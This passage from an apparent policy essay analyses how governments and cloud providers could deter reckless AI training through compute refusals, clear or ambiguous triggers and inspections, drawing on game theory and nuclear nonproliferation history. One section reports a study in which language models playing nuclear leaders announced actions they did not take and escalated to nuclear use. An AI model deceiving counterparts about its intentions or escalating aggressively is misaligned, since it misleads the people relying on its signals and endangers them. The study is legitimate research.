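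Legal risk could lead a provider either to refuse computing power or to keep supplying it. A customer might sue for breach of contract if its provider ended a training run on mere suspicion. Parler failed to restore its service through the courts, but it had broken published rules, and no comparable rules on dangerous training appear to exist. If the law instead made a provider liable for helping an unlicensed developer, continuing the service would be the greater risk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes such a duty, requiring providers to deny computing power above a set threshold to anyone whose identity they have not verified.

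Critics have argued that identity checks conflict with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues reply that few companies train at this scale, and that privacy law mainly protects individuals. This answers the domestic objection well but is less likely to satisfy foreign customers, who may fear that an American provider will pass information to its government. They could move to providers elsewhere, where the checks and refusals would not apply.

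### When a refusal would change the race

A provider acting alone can usually only delay a developer, because the developer can look for another supplier. As with sabotage in the payoff example, even an interruption that is sure to happen won't deter a developer facing a cautious rival unless it lowers the developer's chance of coming first to below 60%.

A single provider's refusal could matter when the leading developers are only weeks apart and the one refused has no other supplier ready. The social network Parler needed about five weeks to return after Amazon stopped hosting it. But a developer that expected a refusal would reserve chips elsewhere in advance or build its own data centre, so the threat would make that developer harder to stop. A provider has the most influence over a developer that can't easily switch, perhaps because its software is designed around that provider's chips.

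Suppose instead that five providers could each supply the whole run, and that each would independently notice and refuse with a probability of 0.7. The developer needs only one to accept, so the chance that all five refuse is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. That is below the deterrence threshold of 0.25, even though any one provider would probably refuse. To reach the threshold, each provider's probability of refusing would have to be about 0.76. If one of the five would always accept, q is zero whatever the others promise.

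A legal duty would change this calculation by making the providers' decisions depend on each other. If the only doubt was whether the government would enforce the duty at all, and developers thought it 70% likely to do so, q would be 0.7 instead of 0.17. Providers would also no longer fear losing the customer to a domestic competitor, and they would have a defence if the customer sued. A voluntary agreement among providers could achieve some of this, but rivals who jointly refuse to serve a customer may break competition law, and any of them could leave if offered a large enough contract.

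The duty would have to be public and apply to every large operator, including developers that own their chips, to reassure cautious developers as well as deter reckless ones. It would work best if providers had to refuse any run above the threshold until a regulator approved it, because they wouldn't have to judge how dangerous a model was or decide whether to offend a customer. The regulator would still have to be willing to withhold approval from a leading American company.

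Even then, an American law could restrain a Chinese developer only if the developer needed American chips. No American provider could stop a developer with enough Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre, so American companies would need assurance from the Chinese government that somebody would.

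## Clear triggers or deliberate ambiguity

A government that is willing to stop dangerous training still has to decide how much to say in advance. It can publish the trigger and its planned response, or it can leave developers unsure what the trigger is, how it would respond, or whether it would respond at all. People who argue about strategic ambiguity often conflate these three kinds of uncertainty, although they affect a race differently.

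### A published line and the space below it

With a clear trigger, a careful developer knows what to avoid and is unlikely to cross the line by mistake. Everyone can also see whether the government responds as promised when a project crosses the line. If it does, other developers have good reason to expect the same next time.

Many of the arguments about whether commitments should be clear or ambiguous come from the debate over whether the United States should promise to defend Taiwan. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* lists what a clear promise would need beyond an announcement: defined triggers, a specified response, the means to carry it out, lasting political support at home, and conditions that discourage Taiwan from becoming reckless. A commitment to stop dangerous AI training would need much the same.

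The drawback of a published line is that a reckless developer also learns from it how far it can go. Under the American chip rule of November 2026, a data centre can give a Chinese company access to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips without a licence but needs one for 770, though the danger is almost the same. A government that lets a project cross a published line also visibly breaks its word, and it would lose less face if it had been ambiguous. That makes ambiguity attractive to governments, but it also gives developers a reason to distrust ambiguous commitments.

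Hendrycks and Khoja argue that triggers need not be precise. They compare them to legal terms such as "reasonable", which constrain people without exact definitions. They consider tax law, which mostly avoids such terms, particularly fragile. They accept that vagueness has limits, since rivals would learn very little from a threat to sabotage anyone who builds "AGI". They expect governments to start with ambiguous lines and clarify them by discussing specific developments.

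The legal comparison works better for a domestic regulator than for a state threatening sabotage. People can often predict what a court will call reasonable because courts have decided many similar cases, and a wrong guess usually leads to a fine or damages. A regulator that reviewed dozens of projects and published its reasons could build a similar record. A state that threatened to disable a rival's intelligence recursion would have no earlier cases, and the first wrong guess could start a war.

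### A worked example of an uncertain limit

Suppose a developer gains s from a project of size s, but nothing if the government stops it. If everyone knows the limit is 100, the developer chooses a size just below 100.

Now suppose that the government keeps the limit secret, and that the developer considers every value between 100 − a and 100 + a equally likely. A project of size 100 − a is still safe. A larger one, up to 100 + a, survives with probability (100 + a − s)/(2a), so its expected value is

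s(100 + a − s)/(2a).

This is highest when s is (100 + a)/2. The developer can grow to 100 − a without any risk, so it chooses the larger of the two values.

| a | Possible limits | Size chosen | Chance that the government stops it | Average size completed, counting stopped projects as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | just under 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 to 120 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 33 | 67 to 133 | 67 | 0 | 67 |
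| 50 | 50 to 150 | 75 | 25% | 56 |
| 75 | 25 to 175 | 87.5 | 42% | 51 |
| 100 | 0 to 200 | 100 | 50% | 50 |

Moderate ambiguity removes the safe zone just below 100. While a is below about 33, the developer stays at the bottom of the range and the government never has to act. Above that, the guaranteed safe size is so small that the developer prefers to risk being stopped. The average size completed keeps falling, but only because the government stops more projects. A regulator that can halt a project by legal order might accept that, but a state that would have to use sabotage or force probably shouldn't.

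The result depends on how much the developer gains from size, and ambiguity restrains developers least when they most want to win. In a race, a slightly larger project might be worth much more because it comes first. If the gain rises with the square of the size, the developer chooses the larger of 100 − a and two thirds of (100 + a). The size then falls only to 80, when a is 20, and is back at 100 when a is 50. At a = 100, the developer builds a project of 133, larger than the 100 it would build under a known limit, and has a two-thirds chance of losing it.

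A penalty has the opposite effect. If the gain is again s but a stopped developer also loses 50, the size falls to 50 when a is 50, and is still only 75 when a is 100. A government that wants to be vague about the limit should therefore set a large penalty for crossing it.

A government could get the same result as moderate ambiguity by publishing a limit of 67. Ambiguity is useful mainly when the government can't promise to enforce that limit, perhaps because it is willing to stop some projects of that size but not all of them. Bluffing doesn't have the same effect, because developers who know that the government would never act below 100 ignore the lower half of the range and build 100 again.

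Even a precise limit may not deter a developer that doubts the government would act at all. Suppose the limit is known to be 100 and the largest project the developer could build is 200. It can build 100 safely, or build 200 and hope the government does nothing. If it thinks the government has a 60% chance of acting, the larger project is worth 80 on average, so it stays within the limit. If it thinks the chance is 40%, the larger project is worth 120, so it ignores the limit.

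### Threats that leave something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) argues that someone making a threat should normally say that he will act, not that he may. Saying "may" admits that he still has a choice, and the other side can guess that he would rather not act because acting would hurt him. If he is then defied and does nothing, he can tell himself that he wasn't caught bluffing, but he confirms the other side's guess.

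But Schelling also shows why a threat that might not be carried out can be better than one that certainly will be. Suppose a developer gains 1 by defying the government's threat if the government doesn't carry it out, and loses X if it does. The developer complies when the chance of the threat being carried out exceeds 1/(1 + X). If X is 9, a chance just over 10% is enough.

A smaller chance also means fewer accidents. Suppose that the government gains 1 if the developer complies and loses Y if it carries out the threat. Schelling assumes that the chance of carrying it out by mistake, against someone who has complied, is proportional to π, and writes it as απ. The threat is worth making if

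1/(1 + X) < π < 1/[α(1 + Y)].

The monitoring in an earlier example flagged 80% of dangerous projects and 10% of harmless ones, which makes α 0.125. If a government was certain to act against a defiant developer, it could justify the threat only if Y was below 7. If it cut the chance of acting to just over 10%, it could justify threatening a response with a Y of almost 79. A government can therefore threaten a drastic response if it makes that response unlikely, as long as the small chance is real and developers believe in it.

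For Schelling, that chance has to come from something the threatener doesn't fully control. If one person in a rowing boat threatens to drown both of them unless the other rows, the other won't believe him, but the threat is more convincing if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, because neither can then be sure of staying dry. Brinkmanship likewise creates a shared risk of war that neither side can completely remove. Such a threat also remains credible after it has been defied, because getting through one round without disaster is no evidence that the next will be safer.

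Most of Schelling's examples involve enemies who share a risk of nuclear war. A government outside the AI race would have little reason to accept such a risk, and a cloud provider would have none. But they could use chance more safely by selecting projects for inspection at random. Suppose that inspectors visit a random 30% of large projects, that they always recognise one that has crossed the trigger, and that a law requires the regulator to halt it, with no discretion. The probability of intervention, q, is then 0.3, which is above both thresholds in the payoff example (0.22 and 0.25). The trigger and response are clear, and a careful developer has little to fear from a visit.

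Secrecy about who is monitoring can work similarly. If three of ten cloud providers monitor their customers for dangerous training and say so publicly, a reckless developer will use one of the other seven. If it can't tell which three they are, it has a 30% chance of choosing one that monitors. Research on crime has examined concealed self-protective devices, which also benefit people who don't have them. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) adds that people will therefore buy too few of them. Providers might likewise leave the monitoring to each other unless the law required some of them to do it.

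Schelling also distinguishes between threats to keep a rival from starting something and threats to make a rival stop. To make a rival stop, the threatener often has to begin the punishment and continue until the rival complies. If the punishment carries a 1% risk of disaster each week, the total risk is about 4% after a month and 41% after a year. This is a good reason to set triggers that take effect before a large training run begins. A government that waited until the run was under way would have to force the developer to give up something it already had.

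### Doubt about what a rival has built

Baliga and Sjöström model a different kind of ambiguity, in which the possible target of an attack hides its own strength. A small power without advanced weapons secretly decides whether to invest in them, and the investment may fail. The small power then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. After that, a big power decides whether to attack.

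The big power may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that attacks even a country it knows to be armed, or an opportunist. An opportunist attacks an unarmed country but is deterred by an armed one, unless it has reason to think that country is especially dangerous. The small power is usually normal but has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning it might share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find the small power's weapons but can't tell whether it is normal or crazy.

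An example with invented numbers shows how hiding can reduce arming. Suppose the big power has a 40% chance of being a dove, 40% of being an opportunist and 20% of being a hawk. If attacked, the small power loses 10 when unarmed and 5 when armed. Investing reduces its payoff by 1.25 and succeeds half the time.

If everyone can see the small power's weapons, both hawks and opportunists attack when it is unarmed, and its expected loss is 6. Only hawks attack when it is armed, and its expected loss is 1. Investing gives it a 50% chance of cutting that loss from 6 to 1, which is worth 2.5, so a normal small power invests. If nobody can see the weapons, they reduce the harm from an attack but no longer affect the chance of one. Investing is then worthwhile only if the chance of an attack exceeds 50%. A normal small power invests some of the time, just often enough to keep some opportunists from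 attacking.

Ambiguity thus substitutes for weapons, but it also sometimes leads opportunists to attack a country that turns out to be armed. In this example, the chance of an attack rises from 40% when everything is visible to 50% when nothing is. Baliga and Sjöström find that ambiguity can therefore leave the big power better off and the small power worse off.

In a version of the model with communication, the big power sends a message before the small power decides whether to arm itself. The message has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody. For some parameter values, opportunists send a tough message, which works as a demand for inspections, because they want to know whether an attack would be safe. Hawks and doves have already decided whether to attack, so they send a conciliatory message to discourage the small power from arming. After the tough message, the small power always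 tries to arm itself and admits inspectors if it succeeds. After the conciliatory one, a normal small power tries only some of the time and never admits inspectors. This works only if hawks are not too common among the senders of conciliatory messages. Otherwise, the small power would try to arm itself anyway.

A demand for inspections can therefore increase the activity it is meant to limit if the other side thinks a clean result would invite an attack. If MAIM's threats led to inspections, as some of its supporters hope, a state that was behind in AI might race harder before inspections revealed how weak it was. An inspecting government could reduce the problem by promising not to exploit what it learned, but the big power in the model can't make such a promise believable.

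The model fits AI projects badly in one important way. Doubt about whether a small power has weapons protects it because opportunists are less willing to attack an armed country, but under MAIM a rival becomes more willing to attack as a project gets closer to superintelligence. If a finished system would deter attackers but an unfinished one attracts them, hiding progress could protect a developer late in a project but endanger it earlier. The model therefore gives some support to hiding finished capabilities, but little to hiding a dangerous project's progress.

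### Keeping both rivals unsure

A third party that stands between two rivals has to influence both, which the political scientist Timothy Crawford calls pivotal deterrence. *Book Review by Jeffrey W. Knopf of Pivotal Deterrence* (Knopf, 2006) describes two threats that the third party, or pivot, can make. If a rival wants the pivot's help before starting a war, the pivot can threaten to stay neutral. If a rival would start a war as long as the pivot stayed neutral, the pivot has to threaten to join the other side. Either threat could encourage the other rival, so Crawford argues that the pivot should keep both unsure of what it would do.

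Pivotal deterrence requires a pivot strong enough to change the outcome, and rivals that fear each other more than they fear the pivot. It tends to fail when either rival can find another useful ally. Crawford's two successful cases are Bismarck's efforts to keep Austria and Russia from fighting in the 1870s and American efforts to restrain Greece and Turkey over Cyprus in the 1960s. Britain in 1914 is one of his two failures. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson describes how the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany neutrality nor give France and Russia firm guarantees, and notes that people have blamed the war on such vagueness. Crawford thinks Grey's ambiguity did restrain France and Germany somewhat in the last days before the war, though not enough. Four cases are too few to establish how often the strategy works, though they can show that it is possible.

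For AI, a government might act as a pivot between two domestic companies, or a chip supplier between two companies that both depend on it. The pivot could discourage racing without stopping anyone. In the payoff example, it could respond to one developer's racing by giving the cautious rival enough computing power to raise that rival's chance of coming first from 20% to more than 40%. Racing alone would then be worth less than 60 − 10 = 50, and the developer would do better to be cautious too. Helping the cautious side could speed up AI development overall, so the pivot would have to require that side to remain cautious in return.

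Such a pivot may have less need to be ambiguous. It could tell both companies that it would move its support from whichever one raced to the other, and the warning to one wouldn't undermine the warning to the other. Ambiguity would be harder to avoid if the pivot couldn't tell who had started racing. Each company might then try to make the other look responsible, much as Knopf describes rivals manoeuvring each other into escalating first. The pivot would also have little influence over a developer that could do without its support because it had its own chips or a foreign investor.

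The United States has long used ambiguity to deter both sides in the Taiwan Strait. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes a policy of leaving it unclear whether, and how far, American forces would intervene. The policy is meant to deter China from attacking, because the United States might intervene, and to discourage Taiwan from provoking an attack, because it might have to fight alone.

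*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, which models American ambiguity about defending Taiwan, finds that open neutrality invites Chinese aggression, while a firm promise of protection leads Taiwan to spend less on its own defence. Deterrence is strongest when neither side can put a probability on American intervention, because China then behaves as if the United States would defend Taiwan, and Taiwan behaves as if it would not. Only a power much stronger than its rival can use ambiguity this way. When the two are close to equal and the rival can offer guarantees of its own, the stronger one has to promise protection firmly so that its partner doesn't change sides.

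This result is less helpful for AI than it looks. Ambiguity works in the model because Taiwan doesn't rely on American help, but a cautious AI developer needs to rely on the third party to stop a reckless rival. Otherwise, the cautious developer will race to protect itself.

Suppose developers believe only that q lies between 0.05 and 0.4, and judge each choice by its worst case. If a developer expects its rival to be cautious, the worst case for racing is q = 0.4, which makes racing worth 38. Caution is worth 50, so the developer is cautious. If it expects its rival to race, the worst case for caution is q = 0.05, which makes caution worth only 24. Racing is worth at least 32, so it races too. Ambiguity therefore makes mutual caution stable, but it doesn't protect a developer that expects its rival to race.

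Developers who hope for the best would instead assume that q was 0.05 against a cautious rival, value racing at 66, and race. Whether ambiguity deters racing therefore depends on how optimistic the decision-makers are, and people who found AI companies may well be more optimistic than generals.

### Groups facing a threshold they cannot see

Economists have tested uncertain thresholds in laboratory games about climate change. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg with 500 people. Their game had five versions, each played by ten groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15.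 Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% |
| Somewhere from 145 to 155 | 40% |
| Somewhere from 140 to 160 | 0% |
| Somewhere from 135 to 165 | 0% |
| Somewhere from 100 to 200 | 0% |

Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, had predicted that groups would succeed when uncertainty about the threshold was below a certain level and fail when it was above it. That level can be roughly estimated from the payoffs. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by about 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. Buying it therefore pays only when R is below about 16. The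 dividing line should fall between the range from 145 to 155, which is 10 chips wide, and the next range, which is 20 chips wide.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that groups still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the consequences of crossing a threshold would be, but stopped cooperating when they were unsure where the threshold was. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that all groups succeeded when the threshold was known, and that uncertainty did the most harm when players didn't even know how likely each possible value was. These results suggest that a third party should be clear about where the trigger lies, even if it leaves its response partly open.

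Governments might hope to start with a vague line and clarify it later, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. Hurlstone and colleagues tested something similar with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these learned before the sixth round that the range had narrowed.

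Narrowing the range of possible thresholds to between $108 and $132 encouraged cooperation and made disaster less likely, though not reliably, while narrowing it to between $84 and $156 did not. Late clarification can therefore help if it is precise, but a government that waits to clarify its triggers may find that developers have already given up on cooperating. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an intermediate target, halfway through the game, modestly improved a group's chance of meeting the final one. This lends some support to using several triggers, with mild responses at the early ones.

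These games resemble an AI race in which safety depends on what all the developers do together. They are a poorer guide to a trigger for each project separately, since a developer can stay below such a trigger whatever its rivals do. Moderate ambiguity made a lone developer more careful in the example of the uncertain limit, but similar uncertainty made groups fail in the laboratory because each player doubted that its own contribution would matter. A government should therefore set a more precise limit for a whole industry, such as a cap on its total computing power, than for individual projects.

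The stakes also matter. If each player in Barrett and Dannenberg's game had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, an extra chip would have been worth buying even with a range of 100. Developers who believe racing could kill everyone might cooperate despite much greater uncertainty, but only if they believe it strongly enough to give up profits. Two governments or a few companies can also negotiate for longer and watch each other more closely than ten strangers in a laboratory.

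### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Companies and states can also threaten each other repeatedly, learn whether the threats are serious and lie about their plans. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied this by having three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announced one. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

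Threats mostly failed. Payne counted 268 actions at the nuclear level, including threats, alerts and the use of weapons, and opponents de-escalated after 25% of them. When a player had used tactical nuclear weapons or gone further, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time. The few successes came from players who had already shown they would carry out their threats.

Payne also concludes that credibility on both sides could speed up escalation. He bases this largely on the three games in which a model played itself:

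| Players | How far each trusted the other's signals | First nuclear step | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

This is weak evidence that credibility caused escalation, because each pair played only one game and two of the results point the other way. The pair with the least credibility reached the nuclear level first, and the two copies of GPT-5.2, which trusted each other's signals, never went beyond nuclear alerts and posturing. The games do show that credible threats don't guarantee restraint.

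It matters more what others have learned to expect from a player. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. Its opponents took advantage, and it lost all four of its games against other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight, partly because its opponents expected it to hold back. A developer may similarly misjudge a government that has let earlier projects proceed if an election or an accident suddenly makes it willing to act.

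Gemini came closest to deliberate ambiguity. It described its unpredictability as a strategic asset, and its actions matched its announcements only about half the time. It won four of its twelve games against other models, compared with six for GPT-5.2 and eight for Claude. Ambiguity may have contributed to that poor record, but the models differed in many other ways, so the games can't isolate its effect.

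Very little of this applies directly to an outside enforcer, because no third party took part and the players were already in a crisis over territory or survival. No model chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a small one to surrender. Human leaders do sometimes make concessions, so how often threats failed is probably a poor guide to how people would respond. Payne cites a study in which language models were considerably more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The accidents are more instructive, because GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war after choosing a lesser step that the simulation escalated by chance. A government that relies on a risk it doesn't fully control has to accept that this can happen.

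### Ambiguity or an open refusal

If a government won't make a clear commitment, ambiguity usually restrains developers more than openly refusing to intervene. In the example of the uncertain limit, a developer able to build a project of 200 would build all of it if the government promised never to act, but only 100 even under the widest ambiguity. Hurlstone and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, groups cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

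But an open refusal at least doesn't mislead cautious developers. Suppose one developer trusts the government's hints and holds back while its rival races. If the government then does nothing, that developer gets 20 in the payoff example instead of the 40 it could have had by racing. A developer that knew the government wouldn't step in might still race, but it could also seek an agreement with its rival or look for another enforcer.

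Ambiguity can discourage other enforcers too. Just Security's *Strategic Ambiguity Isn't Working to Deter China on Taiwan* argues that American vagueness makes each ally wait for someone else to defend the island. The same could happen among governments or cloud providers. Suppose two governments, deciding independently, would each have a 30% chance of stopping a reckless project. The chance that at least one of them stopped it would be 51%. If each relied on the other and its own chance fell to 10%, the combined chance would be only 19%, which is too little to deter developers. If one government openly refused to act and the other responded by raising its own chance to 40%, developers would face a stronger threat than the 19% under shared ambiguity.

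Ambiguity also tends to deter less each time a project crosses the line and nothing happens. Suppose developers think a government is 70% likely to be willing to act, and that a willing government would stop 40% of the projects that cross the line. Then q starts at 0.28, which is enough to keep them cautious. After one project crosses the line without a response, they should lower their estimate of the government's willingness to about 58%. This brings q down to 0.23, already below the threshold for racing against a cautious rival. After three such projects, q is about 0.13, and developers have good reason to treat the ambiguity as a refusal. An inspection lottery with published odds and a compulsory response avoids most of this problem, because developers learn nothing about the government's willingness to act when a project escapes inspection.

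## What threats did to nuclear programmes

Since the Second World War, governments have used sanctions, bombing and promises of protection to keep other countries from building nuclear weapons. This history is the closest evidence we have of how a government responds when outsiders threaten a dangerous programme that it values. Some of the enforcers were also third parties. The United States, for example, already had nuclear weapons when it pressured South Korea and Taiwan, so it wasn't racing either country to build them.

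### Sanctions and the programmes that never started

Sanctions appear to have failed against Pakistan. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because of Pakistan's secret uranium enrichment, resumed it in the early 1980s to get Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that cases like this don't show most of what sanctions achieve. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, and the United States began imposing sanctions regularly. Miller finds that sanctions since then have failed to stop existing nuclear weapons programmes but have deterred other countries from starting one.

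Studies of imposed sanctions understate how well threats work because of a selection effect. If a government gives in to a threat and never starts a nuclear programme, nobody imposes sanctions on it, so it doesn't appear in the study. The governments that do appear wanted the bomb enough to ignore the threat, and they are unlikely to change their minds once they are sanctioned.

Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb and 14 never start. The United States imposes sanctions on the other six, and one of them gives up. A study of imposed sanctions would report a success rate of one in six. But if the threat of sanctions kept six of the 14 from starting, then threatened and imposed sanctions together stopped seven of the 12 governments that would otherwise have gone ahead. A careless researcher could credit the threat with all 14, including the eight that would never have started anyway.

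The number of new programmes fell sharply after the policy changed. Nearly a dozen countries started one between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile written around the time his article appeared. Other changes may also have contributed to the fall. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970, and many of the countries with the strongest reasons to want a bomb had already begun. Miller's better evidence is that countries were less likely to start a programme the more they depended on the United States, a pattern that a treaty open to everybody wouldn't produce by itself.

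Countries that depended on American money often depended on American troops too, so it is hard to tell whether they held back because they feared sanctions or because they trusted American protection. In 1976 South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened both South Korea's financing for nuclear power and the wider alliance. South Korea and Taiwan had each started work towards a weapon before they held back. A threat can therefore sometimes stop a programme that is already under way, at least when the target has a lot to lose and gives way before anyone carries out the threat.

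*General Nuclear Compellence* (Anderson, Debs and Monteiro, 2019) makes a similar point about threats of all kinds. A target may concede to avoid a crisis, so the crises that historians study are the cases in which pressure short of a crisis failed.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. A civilian programme could weaken sanctions by giving a government an excuse to acquire the technology, but it also attracts monitoring that can detect weapons work and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

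### Who attacks, and when

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons were targeted. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects every case up to 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. Attacks were more likely if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign policies diverged, and if the target was highly autocratic.

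The estimated coefficient for earlier violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% range is about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is fairly clearly positive, though its size is uncertain. Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and got the same figures, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the finding on new cases.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also find little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States accept serious consequences if they think a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them. This suggests that governments can be more willing to carry out a threat than sceptics of AI deterrence expect. But Fuhrmann's count covers attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both have large arsenals.

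The finding about earlier conflict suggests that an impartial enforcer would be hard to find. The states most willing to bomb a nuclear programme have tended to be the target's enemies, and a target has good reason to doubt that an enemy would leave it alone if it behaved well.

Selection effects also distort the record of attacks, but in the opposite direction from the record of sanctions. Governments usually attack when they know where the target is and expect to destroy it, so past strikes may have had better results than a government could expect against a target it had located less well.

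### Iraq after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a research reactor that France had built near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The reactor had not yet started operating. The raid succeeded militarily, leaving little of the reactor worth repairing.

The raid had a very different effect on Iraq's ambitions. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on several new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. Without the reactor, Iraq had to turn to enriching uranium, which was harder and slower but could be done in buildings that were easier to disguise. The programme was very inefficient, but a decade after the raid Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons.

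The size of Iraq's nuclear programme surprised the UN inspectors who entered the country after the 1991 Gulf War, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Coalition aircraft had bombed the sites their planners knew about, but the planners had missed important ones. Iraq's case is the strongest historical support for the argument that threats lead to concealment.

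In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. French technicians and international inspectors would also have been watching it. If he is right, Israel removed a fairly weak path to the bomb and Iraq replaced it with one that nobody was watching. Some people still defend the raid because they think Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb by 1991.

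But Iraq had other reasons to want nuclear weapons. It was already at war with Iran when Israel attacked, and Saddam Hussein might have started a weapons programme later anyway. The new sources are good evidence of when the programme began and what prompted it, but they can't show what he would have done over the next decade without the raid.

Even if an attack makes a government more determined to build a bomb, whether it was worth making depends on how long the attacker needs to delay the bomb. Suppose that without an attack a government has a 40% chance of deciding to build a bomb and would take eight years. After an attack the chance is 90%, but the work takes 12 years. After ten years, the attack has reduced the chance that the government has a bomb from 40% to zero, but after 15 years it has raised that chance from 40% to 90%. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, therefore judges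 methods of preventing proliferation by both their chance of success and the dangerous reactions they may provoke.

Braut-Hegghammer sees only three ways for an attacker to use the time a strike gains, which are further strikes, containment or regime change. She thinks all three went badly in Iraq between 1991 and 2003. That seems too harsh on containment. Inspectors dismantled the nuclear programme after the Gulf War while sanctions restricted what Iraq could buy, and American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found that Saddam had not restarted it. The 1981 bombing had driven the programme into secrecy, and inspectors with the right to enter sites did much to end it.

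The Osirak case doesn't apply to every attack either. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had been building in secret, and Syria is not known to have tried to replace it. Syria had relied heavily on North Korean help and fell into civil war four years later. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the journal International Security, says the danger comes mainly from states with advanced nuclear capabilities, which can respond to an attack by intensifying their efforts.

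### Iran after two wars

Iran had much more advanced capabilities in 2025 than Iraq had in 1981. It had also agreed in 2015 to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% in exchange for relief from sanctions. Sharifi recounts in *With War In Limbo, Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb* that President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and Iran then stepped up its enrichment. Miller (2019) argues that sanctions remain useful only if relief is prompt and meaningful. Iran had learned that it could lose the relief even after making a deal.

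Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan nine days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when the war began. Bombs usually need uranium enriched to about 90%. Iran's stock was enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's standard, if enriched further, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس*.

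Trump immediately said that the strikes had completely destroyed the programme. But the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a leaked early assessment that they had delayed it by a few months, and the Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, hitting more nuclear facilities and killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes.

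The physical damage seems to have lasted. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. He could say much less about the uranium, because by November the IAEA had been unable to track it for about 18 months.

Days after the first American strikes, Iran's president put into force a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA (2025) told its board in November 2025 that inspectors had since returned to many of the undamaged facilities. They had much less access by September 2026, when they visited only the Bushehr power plant, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security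 Council the same month.

An attack can interrupt the monitoring that an enforcer depends on. Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had arranged to see it the next day, but the bombing began first. Inspectors have never visited the plant, and the IAEA doesn't know exactly where it is or what condition it is in (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites*).

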